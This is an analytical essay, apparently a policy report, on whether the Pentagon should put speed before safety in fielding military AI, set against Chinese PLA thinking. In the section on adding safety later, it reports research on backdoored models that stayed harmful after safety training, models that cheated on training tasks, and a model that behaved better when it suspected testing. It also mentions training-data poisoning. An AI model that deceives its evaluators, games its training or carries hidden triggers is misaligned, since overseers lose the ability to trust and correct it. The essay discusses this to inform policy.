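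Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli were among the few serving generals who had seen combat, according to Li. Zhang fought in Vietnam in 1979 and Liu in border clashes in the 1980s. They learned little about drones or satellites from that fighting, but they had seen how plans go wrong under fire.

### Machines that Chinese experts do not trust

Many of the authors Bresnick read doubted that AI was ready for war. They described it as suited to narrow tasks with clear limits and unable to tell combatants from civilians. They worried that users could not understand why a system recommended something, that an enemy could fool it with specially altered inputs, and that people might lose control of it. Several feared that unreliable systems would kill civilians or fire on Chinese troops.

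Their objection was partly practical. They reasoned that soldiers who do not trust a system will use it badly or not at all, so it will add little to combat power. American critics of "safety later" make the same argument.

The authors had little faith that China's testing could show which systems deserve trust. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face in a war. Trials are expensive and can be dangerous, and China lacked common standards for judging the results. Some also warned that testing parts separately is not enough. A drone that performs well alone may fail in a swarm, so engineers have to test the drone first, then the swarm and the network that connects it.

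The articles in the RAND review also describe ways an enemy could exploit the PLA's reliance on AI. An attacker might insert malicious code, enter the software through a backdoor, or bomb the computing centres and power stations that keep it running. Fake signals, maps and videos could deceive both the software and the commander. PLA authors expect problems even without enemy action, including hallucinations, which are false outputs that a model presents as fact, and "information cocoons", in which users stop looking at anything the AI has not shown them. Some worry about errors so unlike human ones that nobody thinks to check for them.

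The four studies differ on how much Chinese writers worry about escalation and loss of control. Wang and colleagues found little about either. Takagi concluded that the PLA discusses runaway weapons and unintended first strikes extensively, and most of the writers Bresnick studied thought new technology could make wars more likely or harder to contain.

The choice of material probably explains much of the difference. Bresnick's search terms included "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" and "strategic stability", and people who write about those subjects naturally discuss escalation. Takagi read essays on theory. The RAND researchers read many engineering papers on matters such as identifying radar signals or assigning targets to drones, where there is little reason to discuss how wars start. The RAND researchers also acknowledge that the PLA may confine sensitive discussions to classified journals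 or leave such questions to civilian experts. Takagi does not count how many essays mention each danger, so his use of "extensively" is hard to check.

One warning in the RAND review shows another possible reason. Shi Haiming and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology wrote that autonomous weapons would make it easier for a "hegemonic country" to intervene in other regions. They worried that American weapons might cause escalation.

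Few authors who are aware of the dangers want China to slow down. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* cites an exception, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, who warned that introducing AI on the basis of vague ideas could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder" to the PLA. Nearly all the other authors wanted China to act urgently. Takagi found essayists arguing that first-class armies design wars and second-class armies respond to them. Some expected today's problems to disappear once AI had changed the nature of fighting, much as the car ended London's horse manure problem. That is possible, but it does not solve current technical problems, such as a sonar program that cannot recognize a submarine.

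### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

The obstacles described so far are particular to the PLA, and it may overcome them. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2018), Andrea and Mauro Gilli, two researchers on military technology, argue that catching up quickly is hard for any rising state. Weapons have become so complex, they write, that copying them is now much harder than it was a century ago, even with global trade and computer espionage. They disagree with the many scholars who assume that a rising state can close a military gap cheaply by using the leading state's research.

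The interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (Gady, 2019) explains why stolen blueprints are not enough to copy a modern weapon. Such a weapon has hundreds of thousands of components, and a tiny flaw in one of them can destroy it. The cooling holes in an engine may be slightly too wide, or the metal of a turbine blade slightly impure. Even a perfect component can corrode because of the metal next to it. Much of the knowledge of how to avoid these faults is tacit, meaning that engineers and workers have learned it by experience and never fully written it down. It is also spread among thousands of people. The blueprints contain only the part that somebody recorded, which may be out of date.

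Before the First World War, an ambitious industrial country could still master naval technology fairly quickly, and Imperial Germany built a fleet to rival Britain's. China had a harder task with jet engines. Mauro Gilli said in an interview that China's most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests in 2019 and that its engineers did not know why. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the decade before the interview. When political scientists objected that a determined state will find a way, Gilli answered that determination cannot replace experience, which takes a long time to build.

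A defender of leapfrogging can accept all of this and still argue that China does not need to copy an American aircraft carrier if it can sink one with missiles. Gady raised this objection himself, comparing anti-ship missiles that cost about a million dollars or less with a carrier that cost more than $13 billion. Mauro Gilli called it valid, but answered that the United States can make such moves too. During the Cold War, its B-1 bomber forced the Soviet Union to spend heavily on air defence. He also thought that China's purchases of carriers, fighters and submarines showed it did not trust missiles alone. This second answer is weaker, because China may want carriers for purposes other than fighting the US Navy near its own coast.

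The argument about complexity still applies to much of what the PLA wants to build. A network that joins satellites, radars, aircraft and missiles is at least as hard to integrate as a fighter, and the writers Bresnick studied complained about that kind of work. The argument applies much less to software, because a copied program runs just as it did for its maker and needs no manufacturing. The PLA can also take models from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek. But even with a perfect copy of a language model, the PLA would still need to obtain data such as recordings of American submarines and connect the model to weapons such as missile batteries.

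The Gillis' argument has held up better for complex drone systems than for simple drones. In 2019 Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had almost faded away, because drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures and needed support that most countries lacked. Three years later Russia invaded Ukraine, and both armies came to use drones in enormous numbers. Cheap, simple drones spread much faster than he had expected. More complex systems have taken longer, and Wang and colleagues note that people still fly most of the drones in that war by hand and that the drones do not cooperate with one another.

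### Diffusion and mass production

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, studies technologies that improve almost everything, such as electricity, computers and AI. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most power from it, even if another country invented it. This spread, called diffusion, often takes decades and depends on large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to each workplace. Germany led in important areas of chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the strongest economy, which Ding attributes largely to how widely it spread machine tools and the skills to use them. He has also argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy.

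For the PLA, this means that a brilliant laboratory matters less than how well hundreds of ordinary units use AI. Each unit needs usable data, working equipment and people who know when to rely on the software. The shortage of AI-literate officers therefore matters more under Ding's theory than under one that focuses on inventions. Takagi gives the military example of France in 1940, which had more and better tanks than Germany but used them mainly to support infantry. Germany built armoured divisions around its tanks and defeated France within weeks. The example also offers the PLA some hope, because Germany won with worse tanks by using them better.

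The strongest counterargument is China's industrial capacity. China dominates the world market for drones and has a large commercial market for self-driving vehicles, whose software the PLA might be able to adapt for supply trucks. Wang and colleagues write that China is also confident it has a complete supply chain for humanoid robots. Cheap, plentiful machines are easier to spread through a military than scarce, expensive ones, and units that can risk breaking a few drones will learn faster. A country that produces at this scale already has much of the skilled workforce that Ding considers essential.

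Factories cannot make up for the PLA's lack of a professional maintenance force, and drones soon become useless if nobody can repair them. Some PLA researchers hope humanoid robots could do the repairs and even carry 3D printers to make spare parts on the battlefield, though they admit the technical difficulties are considerable. Andrea Gilli thought in 2019 that 3D printers could make some components but not the most difficult ones, let alone a whole engine or radar. The PLA's research also focuses much more on weapons than on logistics, and RAND's researchers wonder whether logistics will again lag behind weapons.

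If military AI spreads easily, China may struggle to keep a lead. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) describes two possibilities. Military uses of commercial AI might spread quickly between countries, leaving the first mover with little advantage, or armed forces might find commercial AI hard to adapt, giving the first to succeed a larger one. Easy copying would help China catch up, but it would also help the United States copy China's later advances. A lasting Chinese lead is more likely if adaptation is hard, but the PLA would then have to overcome its shortage of data, its incompatible systems and the weaknesses of its officers.

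## The case for putting speed before safety

American advocates of speed can accept that Chinese officers lack experience and that Chinese data are poor, and still think the United States will waste its own advantages if it takes years to field each new system. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, made this view official policy in January 2026.

### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

In a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth ordered the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. He described military AI as a race for the foreseeable future and concluded that "speed wins". He also told officials to accept that moving too slowly is a greater risk than "imperfect alignment".

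Hegseth backed this with deadlines and new powers. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's work on AI, must arrange for troops to get the latest models within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat delivery within that time as a primary criterion when choosing a model. A Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers", along with contracting, hiring, data sharing and the security approvals that software needs before it can run on military networks. He also wanted AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", a demand that was central to the department's later dispute with Anthropic.

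Three days later, in the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he said the department would now treat such barriers as "operational risks". On this view, a slow test endangers the troops waiting for the system.

Hegseth's changes move much of the testing from before fielding to after it, without abolishing it. The board cannot waive the law, and he asked for "continuous field experimentation", in which operators try out AI, report back within days and receive quick updates.

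Seven Pace-Setting Projects are supposed to show how this works. The failures in the last column below are illustrations, not real incidents.

| Project | Purpose | A possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Elite units and technology companies try out new ways of fighting with and against AI | Drones attack the wrong vehicles |
| Agent Network | AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps by themselves, help with everything from campaign plans to strikes | A recommended strike hits friendly troops |
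| Ender's Foundry | Better and faster combat simulations | Commanders train against an unrealistic enemy |
| Open Arsenal | Turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years | A new weapon relies on a misread report |
| Project Grant | Replace fixed deterrent postures with "dynamic pressure" | An adversary mistakes the pressure for an attack |
| GenAI.mil | Give commercial AI models to three million staff | A report to Congress contains invented facts |
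| Enterprise Agents | Work out how to build and deploy agents for office work | An agent pays the wrong invoice |

Each project has one accountable leader, who reports progress monthly. According to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), the department missed the six-month deadline for the first demonstrations and made no statement about the projects' status. GenAI.mil, at least, was already in wide use by then.

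A critic in Inkstick complained that the strategy measures success by how fast the department adopts technology, not by reliability or performance. This is partly unfair, since Hegseth also asked for measures of "mission impact", though not for error rates.

Hegseth also did not define "imperfect alignment". CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from a Washington think tank, interprets the phrase as referring to AI alignment, meaning how closely a system pursues the objectives that people intend. That is probably right, although Hegseth also used "aligned" in the memorandum to describe policies that agree with one another. Even in the AI sense, the phrase could cover anything from a chatbot that flatters its user to a drone that crosses the wrong border. Hegseth did not say whether he meant only that the Pentagon cannot wait for perfect models or that officials should field targeting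 software with known and serious faults. Few people would dispute the first claim, because no perfect model exists, but the second is far more controversial.

### Catching up with whom?

Hegseth wrote that the military must "build on its lead over our adversaries", so "catch-up first, safety later" is a poor description of his position. Other advocates of speed do talk about catching up, though not always with China. Their arguments call for haste in different parts of the Pentagon's work, depending on which rival they have in mind.

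One version of the argument is that the United States must catch up where China leads. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes the rivalry as a contest over adoption, in which China's strength is scale. Chinese officials can take a commercial technique, buy it for the military and spread it through follow-on contracts, while American bureaucracy often keeps existing technology from reaching the troops. The institute thinks the United States could "leapfrog China", rather than the reverse, by learning and replacing equipment faster. China's stealth drone for ships and its huge drone industry give this version some support. But waiving safety tests would not give the United States more drone factories, so the argument supports investment and faster buying better than it supports less safety work.

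Another argument for speed is that the Pentagon needs to catch up with commercial AI. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, said in June 2026 that the department was "trying to catch up to" what was "basic in the commercial world" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). Many employees already used chatbots at home but did not know which ones they could use at work. In December 2025, only 80,000 people in the department had been using AI. The department launched GenAI.mil 54 days after the order to build it, and by August it had 1.7 million active users, according to a paper for CNAS (2026) whose author had worked on the project at Google. Michael said, as one example of the benefits, that an annual report to Congress might take five hours of staff time instead of 200.

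President Trump made this version national policy on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to close the "capability gap" between the AI available to the public and the AI available to national security staff. The gap was real, and the department narrowed it within months, so this is the best-supported of the three versions. But the evidence is mostly about use. Fortune (2026) noted that nobody yet knew whether the work people produced with these tools was any good. Michael also said he meant "the average employee", not troops in combat, so the rapid spread of office chatbots is weak evidence for fielding weapons quickly.

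Hegseth said at SpaceX that the United States has a lead, but that if it did not act now, it would be "too late to maintain that advantage". Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that a three-month lead in the best models "can disappear quickly" if the other side is better at putting AI to use. Rivals can also copy the models through distillation, which uses a strong model's answers to train a new one. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that they can do this without breaking into the Pentagon's systems, because those systems depend on publicly released models that rivals can learn from.

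Because the US lead is so easy to lose, the United States has good reason to move quickly, but not necessarily to rush safety work. The same article in The Cipher Brief points out that armed forces need years, not months, to turn AI into an advantage in battle. If so, saving a few weeks on evaluating each model will do little to preserve the lead. Estes thought the Pentagon's biggest obstacle was getting from a prototype to "trusted operational use", which depends on clean data, secure networks and clear lines of responsibility.

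### Why waiting could be worse

Advocates of speed say people learn about a technology mainly by using it. Hegseth complained that the department had refused to accept failure, "and so we never fail, which means we never learn". Thousands of soldiers will use a system in ways its developers never imagined and find faults that a small test team would miss.

A study of self-driving cars shows how strong this argument can be. In RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modeled American road deaths. In one scenario, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are only 10% safer than the average human driver. They improve with experience and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are almost perfect, and the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved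 more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined.

Weapons differ from these cars in ways that weaken the comparison. The cars in the model are safer than human drivers from the start, and nobody can assume that about new targeting software. Cars make millions of similar trips, and people notice when they crash. A military may use a weapon rarely and never find out what it hit, so it learns much less from each use. Weapons also face enemies who try to trick them, and the cars don't. Kalra herself warned that a public backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry.

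Testing also cannot reproduce war. Chinese specialists say this about their own trials, and it is equally true of American ones. An extra six months on a test range may therefore prevent fewer failures than officials expect. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticize the Pentagon's approach, agree that the old practice of testing a system once and then using it indefinitely does not suit generative AI, because the models change constantly. If a trial takes six months and developers release a better model every two months, the model being tested will be outdated before the trial ends. But the limits of testing weaken the case for haste, because they give the Pentagon less reason to trust a weapon in war.

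An adversary may not wait until the United States is ready. Hegseth said the United States had been holding a "peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries were in a "wartime arms race". The PLA's short deadlines for AI prototypes give his claim some support. If Beijing decides to attack Taiwan, it will choose the date, and American forces will have to fight with whatever they have by then.

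Delaying a system for more testing can also lead to deaths. Suppose a missile kills sailors because software that would have detected it in time was still in trials. Their deaths are no less serious than if faulty software had fired on them. But an investigator can trace a malfunction to the person who approved the system, while few people will ever blame the official who asked for another six months of tests. Officials who want to protect their careers may therefore test for too long.

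The Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* describes a debate on these issues between two teams of Harvard students. The team defending the administration argued that falling behind technologically was the most dangerous risk and that moving first was the best deterrent. It said an imperfect strategy today was better than a perfect one tomorrow. The other team replied that winning a race "is not a strategy", because new technology does not make a country safer unless the government has the authority, supply chains and rules to use it well. It also doubted that there would be enough energy and computing power to keep accelerating. Both teams agreed that faster development was crucial, but reached no consensus on whether the strategy was sufficient. The organizers assigned the sides, so the arguments are not evidence of what the participants believed.

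### When testing is worth the delay

All these arguments rest on a comparison between the harm from waiting and the harm from failure, which a simple formula makes explicit. Suppose the Pentagon can field a system now or test it first for *d* months. Testing lowers the chance of a serious failure from *p*₀ to *p*₁. A failure causes a loss *L*, and the United States loses an advantage *V* with each month of delay.

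If the Pentagon fields the system now, its expected loss is *p*₀ × *L*. If it tests first, its expected loss is *p*₁ × *L*, plus *V* × *d* for the delay. It should therefore test first only if:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* > *V* × *d*

The left side is the loss that testing prevents, and the right side is the loss that the delay causes, which must be measured in the same unit. The numbers in the next two examples are invented.

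| | Office tool that drafts reports | Software that recommends targets |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious failure without testing (*p*₀) | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of serious failure with testing (*p*₁) | 10% | 5% |
| Loss from a failure (*L*) | 20,000 staff hours | 400 lives |
| Advantage lost per month (*V*) | 50,000 staff hours | 5 lives |
| Delay (*d*) | 3 months | 6 months |
| Loss that testing prevents | 4,000 staff hours | 60 lives |
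| Cost of the delay | 150,000 staff hours | 30 lives |
| Better choice | Field now | Test first |

The office tool is more likely to fail than the targeting software, but the Pentagon should still field it first because its failures do little harm and every month without it wastes a lot of time. Testing would justify delaying the office tool by only about two days, compared with up to 12 months for the targeting software.

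The answer can also change when a war begins. If the targeting software would save 20 lives a month instead of five, a six-month delay would lead to 120 more deaths, and the Pentagon should field the software at once. Hegseth's instruction to weigh risks "as if we were at war" matters because it tells officials to use the wartime value of *V* in peacetime, when targeting software saves few lives. Hegseth could reply that nobody knows when a war will start and that units need months of practice beforehand. That is a good reason to give them the software early for exercises, but a weaker reason to let them use it for real strikes before the tests are finished.

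The real values are much harder to know. A mistake that started a war with a nuclear power would make *L* enormous, even if it was very unlikely, and a delay that lost a war over Taiwan would do the same for *V*. People who disagree about which disaster is more likely can use the same formula and reach opposite conclusions.

The formula also makes the choice between speed and safety look more absolute than it is. The first weeks of testing usually find the most obvious faults, and later weeks find fewer, so a better rule is to keep testing for as long as another week prevents more harm than the delay causes. The military can also make limited use of a system during testing. For example, the software can recommend targets in exercises, and testers can compare its choices with those of experienced officers. This gives troops some of the benefit early and reduces the harm from delay. Models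 also need different amounts of testing depending on their use, such as drafting job descriptions or recommending targets, and a single 30-day deadline for new models does not allow for this.

### Can safety be added later?

Advocates of speed can answer that the Pentagon will fix faults after it fields a system. In the targeting example, if engineers could find and repair half of all dangerous faults before they hurt anyone, whether or not the software had been tested, testing first would save 30 lives instead of 60. The delay would lose the same number. If engineers could catch more than half, fielding first would be better. So the case for speed depends heavily on how well such repairs work.

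Some safety measures are easy to add later. Hegseth told programme managers to insist on modular designs, so that engineers can replace one component without rebuilding the whole system. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's guide for contractors, adds that weapons portfolios must set aside money for such upgrades from the 2028 budget. The military can also improve its training and monitoring while a system is in use.

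The AI model itself is harder to fix. Engineers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to particular lines of code. But CNAS explains that modern AI learns its behaviour from data, and that engineers cannot simply read its internal numbers to see what it will do. In one experiment, researchers trained a program to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the program ignored it and still went right. It had learned the wrong goal, but nobody could have seen this while the coin stayed there. Targeting software could have a similar fault. If it learned to recognize the formation of enemy convoys instead of the vehicles, it would pass every trial in which the convoys kept that formation.

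Engineers may also think they have repaired a model when they have not. CNAS describes an experiment in which researchers at Anthropic trained models to behave normally until a trigger appeared, and then to do harm. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training did not remove the harmful behaviour. Because the researchers planted this behaviour, the experiment does not show how often such faults arise by accident. In other research at Anthropic, models learned to cheat on their training tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Standard safety training made them behave well on prompts like those in the safety training, but not on other tasks.

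The military could replace a faulty model instead of repairing it. CNAS reports that some OpenAI and Anthropic models cheated unusually often, but that later releases were more capable and misbehaved less. If each new model is safer than the last, the 30-day rule brings safety improvements to the troops sooner. But progress has been uneven, and each replacement may have new, undiscovered faults.

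These findings also weaken the case for testing first, because a model may behave better in a test than in real use. In some of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the previous model. When researchers suppressed this awareness, the model misbehaved more often. A long trial could therefore give commanders false confidence. Limits on what a model can access and do are more dependable, since they can contain the effects of a fault nobody has found. They are also easiest to set before the military relies on the system. CNAS expects growing pressure to relax such limits as models become more useful.

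Even a repairable fault needs someone to repair it, and the Pentagon has a poor record on postponed safety work. In 2022 it gave one of its offices the job of overseeing the responsible use of AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that this office had filled only three of its ten positions by February 2026. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still unfinished in April 2026. The council for this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials had other priorities, such as writing guidance on generative AI. "Responsible AI" covers more than safety in the narrow sense, and these problems began before Hegseth's memorandum, but they show how easily postponed work can stay unfinished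 for years.

Assurance is one of the four "pillars" of the White House memorandum of June 2026, which requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assess the memorandum in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen thinks it requires both speed and safeguards rather than treating them as a trade-off. Horowitz thinks it continues more of President Biden's policy than it changes, but doubts that the administration will carry it out. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the same document as a decisive shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption.

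Kane and Chaudhry describe the approach as "adopt now, build the necessary systems later", and object that the memorandum neither makes an office responsible for assurance nor funds it. They overstate the first point, because the memorandum gives named officials 120 days to produce a joint assurance strategy and standard methods for testing AI. But those methods were not due until October 2026, almost nine months after Hegseth ordered the department to start fielding new models within 30 days.

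The Foreign Policy Research Institute, which broadly supports Hegseth's strategy, suggests that whenever the Barrier Removal Board waives a requirement, it should also require continuous evaluation of the system and records that auditors can check. This would make the promise of later safety more credible. Without these conditions, the institute warns, the waivers will build up a "hidden compliance debt" that could make programmes fail when the military needs them most. Hegseth's memorandum requires monthly reports on how quickly the projects deploy AI, but none on how many faults they have found or fixed.

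## The case that safety is part of combat power

An AI system makes a military stronger only if commanders use it and it works when they do. If it fails unpredictably, some people will stop using it and others will rely on it when it is wrong. Critics of putting speed before safety conclude that much of what the Pentagon calls safety work is part of making a weapon effective.

People who want the Pentagon to move faster can hold this view too. In December 2025, Patrick McSpadden, a retired Air Force intelligence officer, urged the Pentagon in Stars and Stripes to field AI as soon as possible. He also warned that if operators do not trust a tool "they will work around it", and that "unused technology does not deliver military advantage".

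### Delivered capability

A simple formula expresses the argument:

delivered capability = potential × share of occasions used × reliability in combat

Potential is what a system would achieve if crews used it on every suitable occasion and it never failed. The formula multiplies the three quantities, so a low value for any one of them lowers the result, however high the others are.

Suppose two programs help drone crews find and strike enemy vehicles (the numbers here are invented). The stronger program could lead crews to 100 vehicles a month, but it works only 70% of the time. Crews have seen it fail without knowing why, so they use it only 40% of the time. The weaker program has a shorter range and could find only 70 vehicles a month, but it works 90% of the time and crews use it 90% of the time.

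| | Stronger program, distrusted | Weaker program, trusted | Stronger program, limits known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential (vehicles a month) | 100 | 70 | 100 |
| Share of occasions used | 40% | 90% | 67% |
| Reliability when used | 70% | 90% | 95% |
| Delivered capability (vehicles a month) | 28 | 57 | 63 |
| Failures a month | 12 | 6 | 3 |

The weaker program delivers twice as many vehicles as the stronger but distrusted one. Even if engineers raised the stronger program's potential by half, it would deliver only 42 vehicles a month.

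The last column shows what testing could add without any change to the software. Suppose testers discover that the stronger program works 95% of the time in clear weather but only 20% of the time in fog, and that it is foggy a third of the time. Crews who know this can use the program in clear weather and find vehicles some other way in fog, and they then do better than crews with the weaker program.

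The formula counts a failure as a missed opportunity, which understates the harm if the program sends a missile into a friendly truck. If a failure does *h* times as much harm as a success does good, the system is worth using only when its reliability exceeds *h*/(1 + *h*). When a failure does three times as much harm, the threshold is 75%. The stronger program's overall reliability of 70% is below that, so crews who trusted it completely would do more harm than crews who avoided it, and ordering everyone to use it would make things worse.

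### From trust to use

*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021), a CSET study of how soldiers and machines work together, defines trust as a person's confidence that a system's conclusions are reliable and that it can do its job. Soldiers leave a good system unused if they trust it too little and follow a bad one if they trust it too much. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do in a given situation.

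The army has plans for supply convoys in which soldiers drive the first truck and the others follow by themselves. RAND researchers estimated that such a convoy would put 37% fewer soldiers at risk. But the soldiers in front need to know what the trucks behind them will do at an obstacle. Konaev and colleagues suggest that engineers design the system so that soldiers can ask it what it will do and get an answer in their own terms.

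Distrust of a machine can outlast the fault that caused it. People often expect a lot from a new machine, then think it less reliable than it is after it makes a mistake. They lose trust especially quickly when errors come early. A military that fields a faulty first version may therefore get less use out of the second, even if engineers have fixed the fault. This is a serious problem for plans to add safety later, although most of the research on this kind of distrust concerns simpler automation than today's AI.

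Lewis cites evidence from Iraq and Afghanistan, where the Pentagon rushed out new equipment for urgent needs, including surveillance systems and defences against roadside bombs. Some units kept using weapons and surveillance platforms they already knew, even when the new ones were better. Lewis explains that commanders may not use a system if they do not fully understand its effects. But these units were avoiding equipment that was unfamiliar, not necessarily unreliable, so more training might have helped them as much as more testing.

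Crews most need to trust a weapon when they have no time to check it. *'It's not science fiction'* (Barrett, 2026) quotes Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the weapons company Epirus, on officers who have seconds to respond to a mass of drones. They can save scarce interceptors by using a directed-energy weapon, which attacks with a beam instead of a missile, but only if they are confident enough in it to fire it. Hiatt has an interest in this argument, since he wants the Air Force to trust weapons like his.

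Haste can also lead the military to trust its systems too much. Lewis says the military needs "Goldilocks" trust, neither too much nor too little, and he blames excessive trust for a Patriot missile crew's downing of a US Navy jet in 2003. Critics told a Washington hearing in September 2026 that AI may choose targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

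Kane and Chaudhry warn in the same article that operators will bypass untested models and that operators will defer to such models too readily. Both can happen, perhaps in the same unit, if it defers to a model until its first bad experience and bypasses it afterward. The remedies are opposite, encouragement for operators who bypass the model and restraint for those who defer to it, so the military has to test the people together with the software to find out which they need.

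People will use some unreliable AI. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, yet GenAI.mil spread through the department within months. Office workers can usually check a draft before sending it, but some combat units have adopted AI quickly too. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force special operations, said his service had turned to available machine learning tools out of necessity during the 2026 war with Iran. He credited AI with having "saved a lot of aircraft", Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*. So soldiers will sometimes use new systems without long trials, and they can come to trust a tool through experience if its benefits are obvious.

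Public trust in AI may not show that China's military would use it more readily than the US military. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25% in the United States. But the survey did not ask soldiers about weapons, and in an earlier study of attitudes to robots, Americans were the most positive. The Chinese military specialists who doubt AI also suggest that not everyone in the military shares the public's enthusiasm.

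### Justified confidence

NSCAI wanted commanders' trust to rest on evidence, and called this "justified confidence". It took the term from an international engineering standard that defines assurance as "grounds for justified confidence". Under the standard, those grounds have to be stronger when people depend more heavily on a system. An analyst who uses software to sort photographs needs some evidence that it works, but the captain of a ship that relies on software to detect missiles needs much more.

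The commission accepted that good performance often involves some risk, and said users had to decide how much confidence was enough in the circumstances. Confidence can be justified even in a system that often fails, if its users know when and how often it fails.

NSCAI's *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* also warns that if AI is unpredictable, leaders could refuse to adopt it, operators could refuse to use it, Congress could refuse to fund it and the public could refuse to support it. Any one of these refusals could keep the military from using the AI at all. This was a prediction, though, and the popularity of chatbots suggests that people tolerate more errors than the commission expected, at least when the stakes are low.

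The former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, goes further in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, calling the supposed conflict between safety and performance a "false dichotomy" because the most accurate and reliable model is also the safest. The title refers to the film *The Hunt for Red October*, in which a Soviet captain switches off his torpedoes' safety features to gain an advantage, and they destroy his own submarine. The former official proposes approving each model for particular missions instead of declaring it safe for government use in general.

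Accuracy is only one part of safety. A model can recognize every tank correctly and still keep attacking after its commander tells it to stop. Making a model more accurate improves both safety and performance almost by definition, but the claim that the two go together needs separate evidence for other kinds of safety work.

### Enemies look for weaknesses

Engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying the chance of a failure by the harm it would do. *Weapons Systems Safety when Deploying AI Technology* objects that this method assumes the chance stays constant, which does not fit naval operations because an enemy can deliberately make a failure more likely.

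If an enemy finds a patch that fools recognition software, it can put the patch on all its vehicles on the first day of an offensive. Every drone that runs the software will fail at the same time, even if the software worked 95% of the time in trials. The enemy might also create a weakness in advance. Lewis warns that an attacker could tamper with training data so that software ignores certain threats or recommends shooting at an airliner.

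Enemies have defeated older American technology in this way before. During the Vietnam War, General William Westmoreland thought new electronic sensors might change the battlefield as much as the helicopter or the tank had. Abou-Elias and Hartung write in *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* that the Viet Cong found fairly simple countermeasures. McSpadden wants the Pentagon to set up "red teams", groups that attack its own AI as an enemy would, to find such failures before combat.

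This argument supports speed as well as testing. Red teams will miss some of an enemy's tricks, and a military that can retrain its software in days will recover from them sooner than one that needs a year. But each update may introduce new faults, so engineers need an equally quick way to test it.

### Friendly fire and civilian deaths

When a missile battery shoots down a friendly jet, the force loses the aircraft and perhaps its crew. Other pilots may then avoid airspace that their own side defends. Civilian deaths can turn the public and allied governments against a war and lead to new restrictions. Under rules the White House issued in 2013 for some counterterrorism operations, officials would not, by default, approve a strike that might cause civilian casualties.

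Lewis's best example of safety work making a force more effective comes from Afghanistan. In response to concern about civilian casualties, American special operations forces re-examined how they chose their targets and found weaknesses that had both endangered civilians and caused missions to fail. After correcting them, the forces harmed fewer civilians and succeeded in more missions. But Lewis gives no figures, and these units were fighting insurgents, not a navy that could launch hundreds of missiles at once.

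His research on friendly fire suggests a similar overlap. In most of the incidents, someone on the same side knew that the target was friendly, but the shooter did not get that information. A system that shares the positions of friendly forces would prevent some of these deaths and also let crews fire sooner at real enemies.

Other precautions have military drawbacks. Lewis lists impatience among the causes of civilian deaths, but a crew that waits for civilians to leave may let its target escape. He accepts that a greater threat can justify a greater risk of mistakes. The Navy's Aegis air defence system already lets a captain adjust that risk to the threat. Near civilian air traffic, the captain can choose a mode in which the system recommends targets and waits for an operator to approve them. During a missile attack, the captain can choose a mode in which it fires without human intervention.

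### Allies

The United States would need allies willing to fight alongside its AI in a war over Taiwan. Suppose an ally's radar detects an aircraft and passes the data to American software, which recommends a strike. If the software mistakes an airliner for a bomber, the ally shares responsibility for the deaths. Its government may refuse to connect the radar until its own engineers have seen how the software performs.

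Konaev and colleagues warn that differences in trust in AI could make allied forces less effective together, since commanders from some countries may be more reluctant to use it than others. Lewis points out that coalitions already struggle with different national rules on the use of force, and that some governments have considered banning autonomous weapons. If an ally stopped cooperating, the United States would lose other support as well as troops. In Helmand, in southern Afghanistan, for example, British aircraft and intelligence helped US Marines find targets.

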